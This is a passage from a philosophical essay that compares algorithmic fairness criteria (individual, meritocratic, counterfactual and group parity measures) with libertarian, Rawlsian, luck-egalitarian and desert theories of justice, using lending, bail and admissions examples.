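The argument from ownership does not apply when the decision-maker is a court or a police force. A judge who sets bail is not disposing of her own property. If anyone in the courtroom has a libertarian claim to be left alone, it is the defendant. Heidari and colleagues' licence to use any algorithm and any data therefore does not extend to the state.

Nozick thought that only a minimal state, limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts, could be justified. He imagined people buying protection from private agencies until one agency dominated a territory and became a state. *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023) connects this story with Baumann and Loi's argument about insurers. Bail differs importantly from insurance because a defendant, unlike a customer offered an insurance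 contract, cannot refuse to deal with the court.

Nozick held that people may resist being judged by an unreliable or unfair procedure. This gives libertarians a reason to demand accuracy from a court, but not from a bank. Suppose an old bail tool wrongly flags 40% of the harmless defendants in each group, while a new one wrongly flags 10% in one group and 15% in the other. Only the old tool has equal false positive rates, but a right to a reliable procedure supports using the new one because it gives every harmless defendant a smaller risk of wrongful detention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the defendant's complaint is non-comparative, because it does not depend on how the court treats anyone else.

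A libertarian may still be able to object to how a person is treated compared with others. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats fairness as the fair allocation of the risk of misclassification, and proposes a causal principle for this instead of equalized odds. A libertarian could accept some principle of this kind for the state, because a state that forbids people to choose another protector seems to have no right to give some of them less reliable justice than others. This argument depends on the state's monopoly on force, so it does not support equal error rates in private lending.

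Nozick argued that people who restrain someone because he is dangerous must compensate him for the disadvantages they impose, as when they forbid an epileptic to drive. By that standard, a bail system is unjust if it detains high-risk defendants for crimes they may commit and does not pay them, no matter how accurate its risk scores are. Varden (2009), however, argues in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist* that compensation cannot remedy the infringement of procedural rights when people have not consented to the state's authority. If she is right, a court could not make up for an unreliable risk score by paying the people it wrongly detained.

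### Rectification

Libertarians can challenge a bank's capital if it derives from stolen land, just as they can challenge the wealth of the warrior families. Nozick's theory therefore includes a principle of rectification, which requires people to correct past violations of the rules for acquiring and transferring property.

Libertarians and egalitarians will disagree about which parts of the past need rectifying. Slavery and the seizure of land violate libertarian rights, and so do laws that stop people from buying homes. But a private bank that refuses to lend in a black neighbourhood does not violate those rights if it uses its own money and nobody forces it to refuse. Libertarians would therefore see no need to rectify much of what egalitarians see as the injustice behind unequal base rates.

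Where there was such a violation, demographic parity is a poor remedy. Suppose that 50 of B's 200 low scorers would have scored high if the government had not seized their grandparents' land. Returning the land or its value might restore their credit, and the bank would then approve 150 people in each group at its existing cutoff. If a regulator instead told the bank to pick 50 of the 200 low scorers at random, the approval rates would be the same. But each wronged applicant would have only a one-in-four chance of getting a loan, which they would have to repay, and the land would not be returned. The bank would also bear the cost, whether or not it had gained from the seizure.

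Usually nobody knows who would own what if the past had been just. Nozick tentatively considered a rule of thumb for such cases, which is to organise society so that the worst-off group is as well off as possible, if that group is the most likely to contain victims of serious injustice or their descendants. This would be a patterned rule adopted for a historical reason, and it resembles Rawls's difference principle more than it resembles any parity criterion. Nozick also allowed that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state for a time.

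## Individual fairness and the choice of a similarity measure

The parity criteria concern averages, so a bank can satisfy them while approving one applicant and refusing another with an almost identical record. To rule this out, Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people.

### The formula and the missing metric

Let M be a decision rule that gives each person x a set of chances Mx, such as a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of a refusal. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, which is small if they are similar for the purpose of the task. Let D measure how far apart two sets of chances are. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people x and y:

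D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Individual fairness requires that the difference in how two people are treated, D, be no larger than the distance between them on the similarity measure. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes/no decision, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The condition allows for lotteries because, if every decision were certain, the difference between a yes and a no would be 1, and any two people less than 1 apart would have to get the same decision.

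Suppose the bank in the lending example measures distance by the difference in credit score. High scorers (0.8) and low scorers (0.2) are 0.6 apart, but the bank lends to every high scorer and no low scorer, so their chances of getting a loan differ by 1 and the bank fails the condition. If a default costs the bank as much as a repaid loan earns, the most profitable policy that meets the condition is to lend to a random 60% of high scorers and no low scorers, which would reduce profit by 40%. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites a similar complaint by Johnson and Jordan, who argued that a distance-based rule of treating like cases alike would forbid sharp legal cutoffs such as a minimum driving age.

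Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition. Lending to 60% of the low scorers and none of the high scorers also satisfies it, because the condition limits how differently two people are treated, not which of them is treated better. Dwork and colleagues let the firm choose among the permitted policies, and it can use linear programming to find the one that minimizes its expected loss. They point out that two advertisers using the same metric might look for different people, one for those with good credit and the other for those with poor credit.

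The formula does not specify the distance measure d, so it places no constraint on decisions until someone chooses one. According to lecture slides from Duke University, every decision rule is fair under some metric. One such metric defines the distance between two people as the difference in how the rule treats them. A bank that approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B would then count as fair, because its metric would put the two groups as far apart as possible. Friedler and colleagues say that the choice of how to represent and compare people "will entirely determine what we mean by fairness".

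Dwork and colleagues do not want the firm to choose the similarity metric. Ideally the metric would capture the truth about who is similar, but they expect to rely on society's best available approximation. They suggest that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they cite Rawls for the idea that it should be public and open to revision. Credit scores and college admissions formulas already serve as rough metrics, as does an experimental cardiology system that finds patients similar to the one a doctor is treating. They admit that one of the hardest parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that a suitable metric is available.

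### One pair of applicants, several distances

Nora applies from group A and Paul from group B. Suppose scores rise with effort within each group, and both applicants are at the 60th percentile of their own group, which is a score of 0.8 for Nora and 0.2 for Paul. Over the past year, Nora put 30% of her income towards savings and debts, while Paul managed 10% because rents are higher where group B's members live.

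| How the metric measures distance | Nora and Paul | Largest permitted gap in their chances | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in credit score | 0.6 | 60 points | Formal equality of opportunity |
| Difference in rank within own group | 0 | None | Roemer's version of luck egalitarianism |
| Difference in share of income set aside | 0.2 | 20 points | Desert for effort |
| 0 for every pair | 0 | None | Equal chances for all |
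| 1 for every pair | 1 | 100 points | Libertarianism |

The formula is the same in every row. With the last metric it places no limit on the bank at all.

Each theory needs more than its metric. The desert metric would let the bank give Paul the better chance, although Nora set aside more of her income. The units also matter. If the regulator measured effort in steps of 5% of income, Nora and Paul would be four steps apart, and the bank could treat them as differently as it liked. A different measure of effort might rank Paul above Nora, since he may have worked longer hours to save his 10%.

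The rank metric is also stricter than Roemer's rule, which requires equal prospects at equal ranks but permits any gap between ranks. The metric forbids a sharp cutoff between the 50th and 51st percentiles. A metric that matched Roemer's rule exactly would set the distance at 0 for people of equal rank and 1 for any other pair.

### Never favouring the worse candidate

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, supply the missing direction. They study a decision-maker who learns by experience, like a bank that sees only whether its own borrowers repay. Their rule is that it must never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still uncertain who is better. If q is an applicant's true quality and p is the applicant's chance of selection, then:

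if q(x) ≥ q(y), then p(x) ≥ p(y)

Under "meritocratic fairness", equally good applicants must have equal chances. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) describes this as a kind of individual fairness that assumes an intrinsic notion of merit. It is stricter than the Lipschitz condition about the order of applicants, but it does not limit how much a small difference in merit can affect their chances. A bank may approve everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it, provided it ranks them correctly.

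The rule makes the lender bear the losses caused by its own ignorance. Suppose the bank has one loan left. It estimates that an applicant from group A has a 65% chance of repaying, give or take 3 points, and that an applicant from group B has a 60% chance, give or take 10. An ordinary lender would choose the applicant from A. Under this rule the bank must give both the same chance of getting the loan, because the applicant from B may be more likely to repay. The algorithms in *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) follow this rule. They treat two people equally until it is certain who is better, and they do not require data on anyone's group. Learning is slower under this restriction. Joseph and colleagues prove that in the worst case the resulting losses are exponentially larger than those of an unrestricted learner.

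"Quality" here means the expected result for people with the same recorded features. Like calibration, the rule therefore does not protect reliable applicants if the bank has recorded little about them. Fleisher also raises the egalitarian objection that oppression affects who acquires merit.

Some later versions of meritocratic fairness answer that objection by changing what counts as merit. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) describes work by Kearns and others in which a person comes ahead of someone from another group only if he or she has the higher percentile rank. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) also compares candidates by relative rank, and its selection policy satisfies demographic parity on average in every round. Nora and Paul would have equal chances under either version, so a luck egalitarian could accept both, even though they are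 described in terms of merit.

### When similar treatment produces equal rates

Dwork and colleagues showed that whether individual fairness guarantees demographic parity depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of applicant, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. When no two people are more than 1 apart on the similarity measure, the Earthmover distance equals the largest gap in approval rates that an individually fair rule can produce. Exact parity is therefore guaranteed only when the Earthmover distance is zero.

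In the lending example, half of A scores high and a third of B does. To make A's pile match B's, we have to move one sixth of it from high to low, a distance of 0.6:

1/6 × 0.6 = 0.1

Any policy that is fair by credit score must keep the two groups' lending rates within 10 percentage points of each other. Lending to 60% of high scorers reaches that limit, with rates of 30% in A and 20% in B. If the bank instead measures similarity by rank within each group, the two groups have the same distribution. The distance between them is then zero, so any fair policy must lend to both at the same rate.

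The 10-point limit equals the gap in base rates. The two are always equal when scores are calibrated and one group scores at least as high as the other at every rank. In such cases, a condition meant to apply to individuals also limits the difference between groups. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva) shows that this condition is closely related to base rate tracking, a group criterion that compares the gap in average scores with the gap in base rates.

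Individual fairness allows two groups to be treated almost entirely differently if the similarity metric places them far apart. Dwork and colleagues give an example of loan adverts, which can be illustrated with a population of 1,000, of whom 100 belong to a minority. The metric, based on something like credit score, sorts people into two clusters. The lower cluster contains 90 members of the minority and 90 of the majority, and the upper one contains the other 10 and 810. Showing better terms to the upper cluster satisfies individual fairness. But a hostile lender could also show the lower cluster an insulting advert, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. If demographic parity were also required, both clusters would need the same chance of seeing the better terms, and the lender could no longer use credit scores at all.

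"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes a compromise that keeps parity between groups but no longer requires similar people in different groups to be treated similarly. It matches each member of the minority with a lottery over members of the majority, spreading the minority as a whole evenly across the majority while keeping the total distance between matched people as small as possible. Each minority member then gets the treatment given to his or her matches. Two people with the same score can now have different chances because they belong to different groups, and the one with the lower chance may well complain.

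### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) considers an employer that adjusts its hiring model because the model favoured men. A man who is then denied an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. Binns argues that this case involves no conflict of principle, although computer scientists usually see a clash between individual and group fairness.

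He takes the principle behind individual fairness to be consistency, or Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. As in the COMPAS dispute, both sides can appeal to it. The man resembles the women only if we leave out their sex, so an employer who equalises interview rates can also claim to be consistent.

Binns sees egalitarianism as the principle behind group fairness, and he argues that a similarity metric can express it equally well while comparing only individuals. For example, if two candidates have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, the metric can count that candidate as better qualified.

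Binns argues that individual justice, the idea that people should be judged on their own circumstances and not by generalisations, does not support individual fairness. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so people are still judged by what others like them have done. Anyone who objects to generalisation should therefore object to using the model.

The remaining disagreement is about why groups differ. Suppose that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. According to Binns, a college that attributes the gap to unjust structures can treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, or adopt demographic parity, while a college that attributes it to personal choices can compare raw scores or require calibration. The rejected man's objection is then to the employer's metric, which may not count those women as similar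 to him.

This argument refutes the idea that the two kinds of measure rest on opposed principles, but Binns goes too far in saying that a college with settled assumptions could "equally choose" either kind. Calibration allows a lender to score people by neighbourhood alone, which a raw metric based on credit history would forbid. Demographic parity allows a college to admit the weakest members of a disadvantaged group, which an adjusted metric would not. The measures in each pair are compatible, but they protect different people. Binns grants that colleges will find it hard to agree on what causes the gap, and may disagree even more about how far they should be responsible for correcting it.

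### Fleisher's objections to individual fairness as a definition

Fleisher accepts that violations of individual fairness are evidence that something is wrong, but he denies that the condition defines fairness or deserves priority over other tests.

One reason is that an algorithm can treat everyone equally badly. A college could reject every applicant, or the makers of a risk tool could raise every defendant's score for no reason. Both would treat similar people similarly, yet everyone affected would have a complaint. A defender could reply that these people suffer an injustice but not unfairness, which is about comparisons. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness notions should be comparison-based. Fleisher answers that a rejected student could aptly call the decision unfair, and that fairness in the narrower sense would matter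 less to anyone trying to make algorithms ethical. The dispute is partly about what "unfair" means, but even in the defender's sense, treating similar people similarly does not show that anyone has been treated acceptably. A college's need for students will usually stop it from rejecting everyone, but a court may have no similar reason to keep risk scores low.

The definition also appears to be circular. Fleisher compares two admissions tools that each learn from a university's past decisions. One favours white applicants, and predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other learns from a policy of affirmative action, and treats a black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each satisfies individual fairness under a suitable metric. Choosing between the metrics requires a view about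 which uses of race are fair, which the definition was supposed to provide. Fleisher considers the reply that a metric can still collect our judgements in one place and help us spot violations of them. He thinks this is a promising defence of the metric's usefulness, but not of the definition.

Researchers have tried to collect judgements of similarity by asking people to compare pairs of individuals and training a model on their answers. If people's errors are random, they will cancel out in a large panel. Fleisher worries that prejudices are often shared, in which case a larger panel reproduces them more reliably. He recommends checking the results with group fairness criteria, which can reveal a bias visible only in the aggregate.

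His last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. They have the same grades and SAT scores of 1300. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, and the committee reasonably remains undecided. Fleisher supposes that indecision means equal distance from an ideal applicant, I:

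d(I, Bridget) = d(I, Claire with 1300)

d(I, Bridget) = d(I, Claire with 1320)

The two distances for Claire must then be equal. But 1320 is a better score than 1300, so the second distance should be smaller. No metric can therefore satisfy all three requirements.

The contradiction depends on treating distance as a measure of how good someone is. A similarity metric only has to represent how alike two people are, and Bridget and Claire can be very different without either being better. Dwork and colleagues observe that a credit score looks like a measure of quality because it has one dimension, and that it is less clear whether a metric combining several attributes can be read this way. The committee's indecision therefore does not prove that a metric is impossible. Fleisher raises a stronger objection when he asks how the committee could justify any particular number for the distance between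 charity work and a science prize.

### Comparing applicants with their counterparts in another group

Counterfactual fairness compares each person with himself or herself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let Ŷ(g) be the decision that a person would receive as a member of group g. For someone in A with features x, the condition is:

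P(Ŷ(A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

A luck egalitarian has a reason to like this. People don't choose their race, so if Paul would have got a loan had he been born into A, he was denied it because of something he did not choose.

Whether a decision passes a counterfactual test depends on what else changes along with the applicant's group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a loan decision that would be the same if the applicant's race or gender were different and all other attributes did not change. Our bank passes that test because it never looks at group membership. The causal version is more demanding because it also changes the attributes that group membership affects. Being born into A might have given Paul a better school, a steadier job and a higher score, and if so the bank fails. Only this version captures what a luck egalitarian cares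 about, since most of the disadvantages of belonging to B come through schools, jobs and savings.

Comparing a person with their counterfactual self still requires a similarity measure. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that users must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. For example, somebody has to decide whether the Paul who belongs to A still has the same parents, and whether those parents still live in the same street.

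Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. They claim that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva, who helped to develop the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that equal rates are compatible with many causal stories, including some in which the algorithm is counterfactually unfair. Suppose a bank lends to the top half of group A and the bottom half of group B. Its lending rates are equal, but if applicants would keep their rank after changing groups, each would get the opposite decision. Silva is right that the two criteria differ, though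 counterfactual fairness does imply equal rates whenever the background traits in the causal model have the same distribution in both groups.

### The Spanish exam

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan test the causal version in *Fairness and Machine Fairness* with the example of an internship that requires fluent English and Spanish. Every student had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish, but only some did. Many Hispanic students speak Spanish at home and are fluent whether or not they took the class. The employer gives every applicant a Spanish exam.

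Suppose Elena, who is Hispanic, and Mark, who is not, both took French. Elena passes the exam and Mark fails. Had Elena not been Hispanic, she would probably have failed too, so the exam is counterfactually unfair. Castro and colleagues think this verdict is wrong, because ethnicity is good evidence of a real qualification in this case and everyone had sufficient opportunity to acquire that qualification, as substantive equality of opportunity demands. If we instead hold Elena's knowledge of Spanish constant and change only her ethnicity, she still passes, and the exam is fair.

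A luck egalitarian's verdict depends on the circumstances of Mark's choice. Elena and Mark made the same choice and differ only in their upbringing, but Mark could have taken Spanish, so his disadvantage is partly the result of his own choice. If he knew that Spanish would be useful and could easily have given up French, a luck egalitarian can accept the exam and regard counterfactual fairness as too strict. If the employer announced the requirement after he had chosen his class, he lost the internship partly through bad luck, and a luck egalitarian has some reason to consider the exam unfair. The exam violates counterfactual fairness in both cases, because the criterion does not depend on what Mark could have done. To satisfy it, the employer would have to disregard Spanish that applicants learned at home and might turn away its most fluent candidates.

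The criterion can also be too lenient. In another of Castro and colleagues' cases, a law school wants an admissions test that race does not affect. Its applicants were randomly assigned to two perfectly integrated high schools. One school has excellent pre-law courses and the other has none, and the law school admits people who passed a pre-law course. Race does not affect anyone's chances, so the policy is counterfactually fair. Yet students at the second school could not take the course, which is clearly a matter of brute luck. Treating high school as a protected attribute would catch this case, but a luck egalitarian would have to do the same for every other unchosen advantage.

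## Whether the criteria really express these theories

If each fairness criterion expressed one political theory, researchers who independently matched criteria with theories should arrive at the same pairs, but often they don't. The table compares the matches made by Heidari and colleagues, Arif Khan and colleagues, and Leben with those in *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023, reprinted in Ferrara's 2026 doctoral thesis). It also includes *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), which discusses how Rawls's principles apply to algorithms.

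| Theory | Criterion | Who makes the match |
|---|---|---|
| Formal equality of opportunity | Ignoring group membership | Heidari and colleagues; Arif Khan and colleagues |
| Formal equality of opportunity | Tests that are equally accurate for every group | Arif Khan and colleagues |
| Rawls's fair equality of opportunity | Accuracy parity | Heidari and colleagues |
| Rawls's fair equality of opportunity | Demographic parity | Heidari and colleagues; Arif Khan and colleagues; *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* |
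| Rawls's fair equality of opportunity | Equalized odds | Heidari and colleagues; Arif Khan and colleagues |
| Egalitarianism in general, from Rawls to Cohen | True-positive-rate parity | Mougan and colleagues |
| Luck egalitarianism | Predictive parity | Heidari and colleagues |
| Desert | True-positive-rate parity | Leben |
| Libertarianism | No restriction on the algorithm | Heidari and colleagues |
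| Libertarianism | Gaps in error rates no larger than the gap in base rates | Leben |
| Libertarianism | Equal distributions of explanations | Mougan and colleagues |

A theory may imply more than one criterion, so two rows for the same theory need not conflict. But Rawls's principle cannot be equivalent to both demographic parity and equalized odds, because even a perfect predictor cannot satisfy both when base rates differ.

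### Why the Rawlsian matches differ

Heidari and colleagues derive both criteria by changing the justifier, and call both Rawlsian because they fit the economists' version of Rawls's principle. They acknowledge in a footnote that Rawls himself counted talent as a justifier and that doing so is controversial. "Rawlsian" therefore describes the form of their equation, not Rawls's view of what may justify inequality.

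This also explains most of their disagreement with Leben. Both accounts of true-positive-rate parity treat the outcome as the justifier and the decision as the benefit, but Leben names the result after the justifier, while they name it after the form of the equation. His label is more informative about the moral assumption.

Where Arif Khan and colleagues appear to agree with Heidari's group about Rawls, they are reporting how computer scientists use his principle, not endorsing that use. They also object to the method of reducing moral reasoning to proofs, which they think hides the moral views that practitioners need to be able to state.

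*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* rejects the match between Rawls's principle and true-positive-rate parity, although both are called equality of opportunity. It argues that if opportunities had been equal, demographic parity should hold, perhaps after allowing for some legitimate difference between applicants. That claim describes a just society. It does not follow that a bank in an unjust society should approve groups at equal rates, because doing so would not remove the underlying injustice.

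The same paper points out that Rawls's principle covers access to positions in society, not the distribution of all goods. A loan is not a position, although it may pay for training or a shop that leads to one. The principle may therefore not apply to a loan for a holiday, whichever criterion we use to represent the principle.

Mougan and colleagues cite Rawls, Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen together as egalitarians who want qualified people to have equal chances of success regardless of background. That description obscures their disagreements, such as whether unchosen talent may justify inequality.

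Arif Khan and colleagues say that a selection process should be equally accurate for every group. Read literally, this is accuracy parity, which Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian. The remaining difference is in how they understand the benefit. Arif Khan and colleagues treat accurate assessment as something owed to entrants in an open competition, while Heidari and colleagues treat each error as an amount of utility that a person receives.

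### Three libertarian criteria

Researchers match libertarianism to conflicting criteria because they read Nozick in incompatible ways. Mougan and colleagues use "liberalism" for the position of Nozick and the economist Milton Friedman, and note that others call it libertarianism. They say it requires equal treatment of individuals regardless of protected characteristics. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a longer version of this account, in which liberals want people treated according to their merits and character rather than their race, gender or socioeconomic status. It lists anti-discrimination laws among the results of liberalism.

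This is a fair description of formal equality of opportunity but not of Nozick's view, since he rejected distribution by merit as another patterned principle. Mougan and colleagues also include Heidari's group among the earlier researchers who translated equal treatment into demographic parity, which is incorrect because Heidari's group matched demographic parity with Rawls.

To measure equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that went into it. For each applicant, the contributions of income, savings and so on add up to the difference between that applicant's score and the average score. Write S₁, …, Sₚ for the contributions of the p features. A model treats the groups equally, on this definition, if:

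(S₁, …, Sₚ) has the same distribution in group A as in group B

The researchers test this by training a second model to guess each person's group from the contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first fails the test.

This test can detect differences between groups even when demographic parity holds. Suppose income raises or lowers scores by 10 points in group A and savings have no effect, while in group B savings raise or lower scores by 10 points and income has no effect. The two groups have the same spread of scores, so their approval rates are equal at any cutoff. But anyone who saw how much income and savings contributed to an applicant's score could tell which group the applicant came from.

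Any model that meets Mougan and colleagues' criterion also meets demographic parity. The contributions add up to the score, so groups with the same distribution of contributions must have the same distribution of scores. Mougan and colleagues prove this and conclude that their criterion is stricter than demographic parity, but the result undermines their case for it. They had objected that demographic parity may force a model to favour members of one group when the other group has better prospects, and that objection also applies to their criterion.

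Their main illustration is blind review, in which reviewers judge papers from Germany and the United Kingdom on quality alone. If one country's papers were better on average, quality would add more to that country's scores, and even perfectly blind reviewers would fail the test. Our bank never looks at anyone's group, but it also fails, because half of group A and only a third of group B score high. Nozick's name is therefore attached both to a licence to use any algorithm and to a restriction tighter than demographic parity, though only the licence resembles what he wrote.

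### Ideal distributions and the errors around them

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that researchers have tied group criteria to theories of distributive justice too quickly, and that choosing better matches would not solve the problem. This is partly self-criticism, since the three had earlier examined the moral case for demographic parity and Loi had co-written Heidari's framework.

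One argument starts from the premises that theories of distributive justice usually concern how benefits should be spread among individuals, whereas group criteria compare groups, and that no real decision system achieves the ideal distribution, whatever the ideal is. Some people will get less than they should, and these shortfalls may affect one group more than another. Its proponents call an unfair spread of shortfalls "structural injustice" (a narrower meaning than the philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the term). They conclude that a group criterion tests how a system's departures from the ideal are spread, not whether the system achieves the ideal.

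A system can pass a test of whether equally deserving individuals are treated equally but fail a test that compares groups, or the reverse. In one example, every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to each member of a small group. If the group is small enough, the grades hardly vary, so the class comes close to the ideal of equal grades for equally deserving students, and the bias shows only when the groups are compared.

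Suppose a bank clerk in our lending example decides each loan by tossing a coin. On average, the clerk would approve 150 people in each group, including half of the repayers (75 of 150 in A and 60 of 120 in B) and half of the defaulters. The bank would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds while turning away half of the people who would have repaid. Equalized odds is supposed to express the view that repayers deserve loans, but nobody who holds that view could call this result just.

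Hertweck and colleagues also warn against turning a theory about individuals into a criterion by replacing "person" with "group". Sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough, shows what can go wrong. Suppose that people need 10 units of food to survive, and that each of two groups has 100 members:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most members | 95 people with 10.2 units | 95 people with 9.8 units |
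| The rest | 5 people with none | 5 people with 20 units |
| Average | 9.69 | 10.31 |
| Members with enough | 95% | 5% |

If we require each group's average to reach 10, group 2 passes and group 1 fails, although nearly everyone in group 2 is starving. Hertweck and colleagues propose comparing the share of each group that has enough instead. The same objection applies to maximin when researchers maximise the average of the worst-off group, as Heidari and colleagues did with the crime forecasts. The worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average, and the method then does not take them into account.

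Looking only at individuals has a problem too, because it can miss inequality between groups. The paper compares two ways of distributing hourly wages of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 among three members of group A and three of a marginalised group B. In the first, wages alternate between the groups from lowest to highest. In the second, the members of B earn 10, 20 and 30 and the members of A earn 40, 50 and 60. The lowest wage is 10 in both, so maximin ranks them equally. But the second looks much worse if the groups are equally talented and motivated.

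These arguments refute the idea that meeting a group criterion is the same as achieving justice, but they weaken the better mappings less than the paper suggests. Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as a departure from an ideal, so the coin-tossing clerk passes because he spreads his errors evenly, however many he makes. Hertweck and colleagues also accept that the right group test depends on the chosen theory, since we cannot say who has lost out until we know what each person should have received. The theory therefore still affects the criterion by setting the ideal that defines an error.

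The equality in a group criterion may have little to do with egalitarianism. A defender of desert who thinks people who would repay should get loans can also want the bank's rate of mistaken refusals to be the same in both groups. He could instead want the rate to stay below some limit in each group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed. Hertweck and colleagues treat the choice between these options as a further moral question, on which reasonable people may disagree.

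Rawls is a partial exception to their first premise. He explained the difference principle by comparing the expectations of representative members of social classes, and he gave fair equality of opportunity priority over it. Comparing groups is therefore part of his theory, not only a check on its implementation. This helps a defender of the Rawlsian matches answer the complaint about groups and individuals, but it does not settle which comparison between groups Rawls's principle requires.

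### Fair predictions and just allocations

A more radical proposal is to keep theories of justice out of the prediction altogether. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, use "fair" only for predictions and "just" only for the rule that turns predictions into decisions. They consider an institution with a fixed number of units of some good and more candidates than units. It first chooses a principle for allocating the good:

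- Equality gives it to the winners of a lottery, or to whoever will leave people's final outcomes most equal.
- Desert gives it to those who contributed most, tried hardest or bore the greatest costs.
- Need gives it to those furthest from survival, from a recognisably human life, or from being able to fulfil their social roles.
- Efficiency gives it to those whose outcomes it would improve most.

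Efficiency and equality of outcomes can require choosing different people even when the institution knows everything relevant. In one example, an institution has two units to give to three candidates, whose outcomes would improve by two, three and four points if they received one. The most efficient choice is the second and third candidates, who would gain the most. Choosing the first and third makes outcomes most equal, because it leaves the three much closer together.

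Institutions can also use the same prediction in opposite ways. A university department might forecast each researcher's h-index, a measure based on publications and citations. If it allocates job interviews by desert, it invites the 10% of applicants with the highest forecasts. If it allocates a career support programme by need, it picks the 10% of its staff with the lowest. Similarly, a bank could give priority to people with the highest repayment scores, while a debt-advice charity could use the same scores to give priority to those with the lowest. Whether the scores are calibrated is settled before either organisation decides anything, so calibration alone cannot express a view about who should be helped.

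Kuppler and colleagues argue that fairness and justice do not conflict and that an institution needs both. For example, a bank's rule of lending to the applicants most likely to repay may justly reward desert, while its algorithm is unfair because it underestimates women's chances of repaying. They add that equality of opportunity is a principle for distributing goods and so cannot justify any particular distribution of errors.

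That last step is hard to accept when the decision follows automatically from the prediction. Our bank lends to every high scorer and nobody else, so an applicant can lose the loan because of an error in her score. Distributing errors among applicants therefore also distributes loans among them.

Kuppler and colleagues' positive account of fair prediction also reintroduces the moral dispute. It requires "error fairness", which means that a model's errors are statistically independent of all the candidates' features, recorded or not. These include features that discrimination law ignores, such as left-handedness, because a public agency is often the only source of the good it allocates and can therefore create a new disadvantaged group. They admit that perfect error fairness may be impossible and present it as an aspiration.

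When the outcome is yes or no, an imperfect score that distinguishes between applicants cannot give them all the same distribution of errors. If the error is the score minus the outcome, an applicant with a score of 0.8 has an error of −0.2 if she repays and 0.8 if she defaults. For an applicant with a score of 0.2, the possible errors are −0.8 and 0.2, so the two distributions cannot match.

The practical test they suggest is weaker. It measures how much of the variation in errors a linear regression on the recorded features can explain. Our bank's scores pass it perfectly because the average error is zero for high scorers and for low scorers in both groups. Yet the bank refuses one in five of A's repayers and one in three of B's. Whether its model is equally accurate for everyone depends on whether we compare people with the same score or people with the same outcome. That is the choice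 between calibration and equalized odds, which separating fairness from justice was meant to avoid.

### One decision and a whole life

Luck egalitarians care about how people's lives go as a whole, but a lender sees only one episode. Suppose a town decides whether each resident gets a school place, a job, a flat, a loan and a promotion, and half of group A and half of group B succeed each time. If the same people succeed every time, half the residents get everything and half get nothing. If the successes are mixed, most people get two or three of the five. Every decision meets demographic parity in both cases. A luck egalitarian would want to know how much of the inequality in the first case came from choice, which nobody can learn by checking the decisions one at a time.

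A defender of the mappings can reply that no single decision-maker is responsible for a person's whole life. Dwork and colleagues quote the economist Caterina Calsamiglia, who describes "local distributive justice problems" in which each policymaker is responsible for equal opportunity on one specific issue. She adds that philosophers differ mainly about which characteristics should count as irrelevant. If so, a bank can apply a theory locally by adopting the theory's list of irrelevant characteristics and leaving schools and wages to others.

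Kuppler and colleagues also work with local justice, but their conclusion lends less support to the mappings. They class the theories of Rawls, Nozick and Dworkin as global because these concern the basic structure of society, and they think such theories offer little guidance on particular allocations. They therefore use the more modest principles of equality, desert, need and efficiency, and let the choice between them depend on the case.

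The local reply is a reasonable account of what a bank can be held responsible for, but local fairness need not produce global fairness. In Liu and colleagues' model of Rawls's principle, for example, equal chances of admission for equally talented applicants would not have given them equal prospects of a good job. A local version of Rawls's theory is therefore a different theory and needs its own defence.

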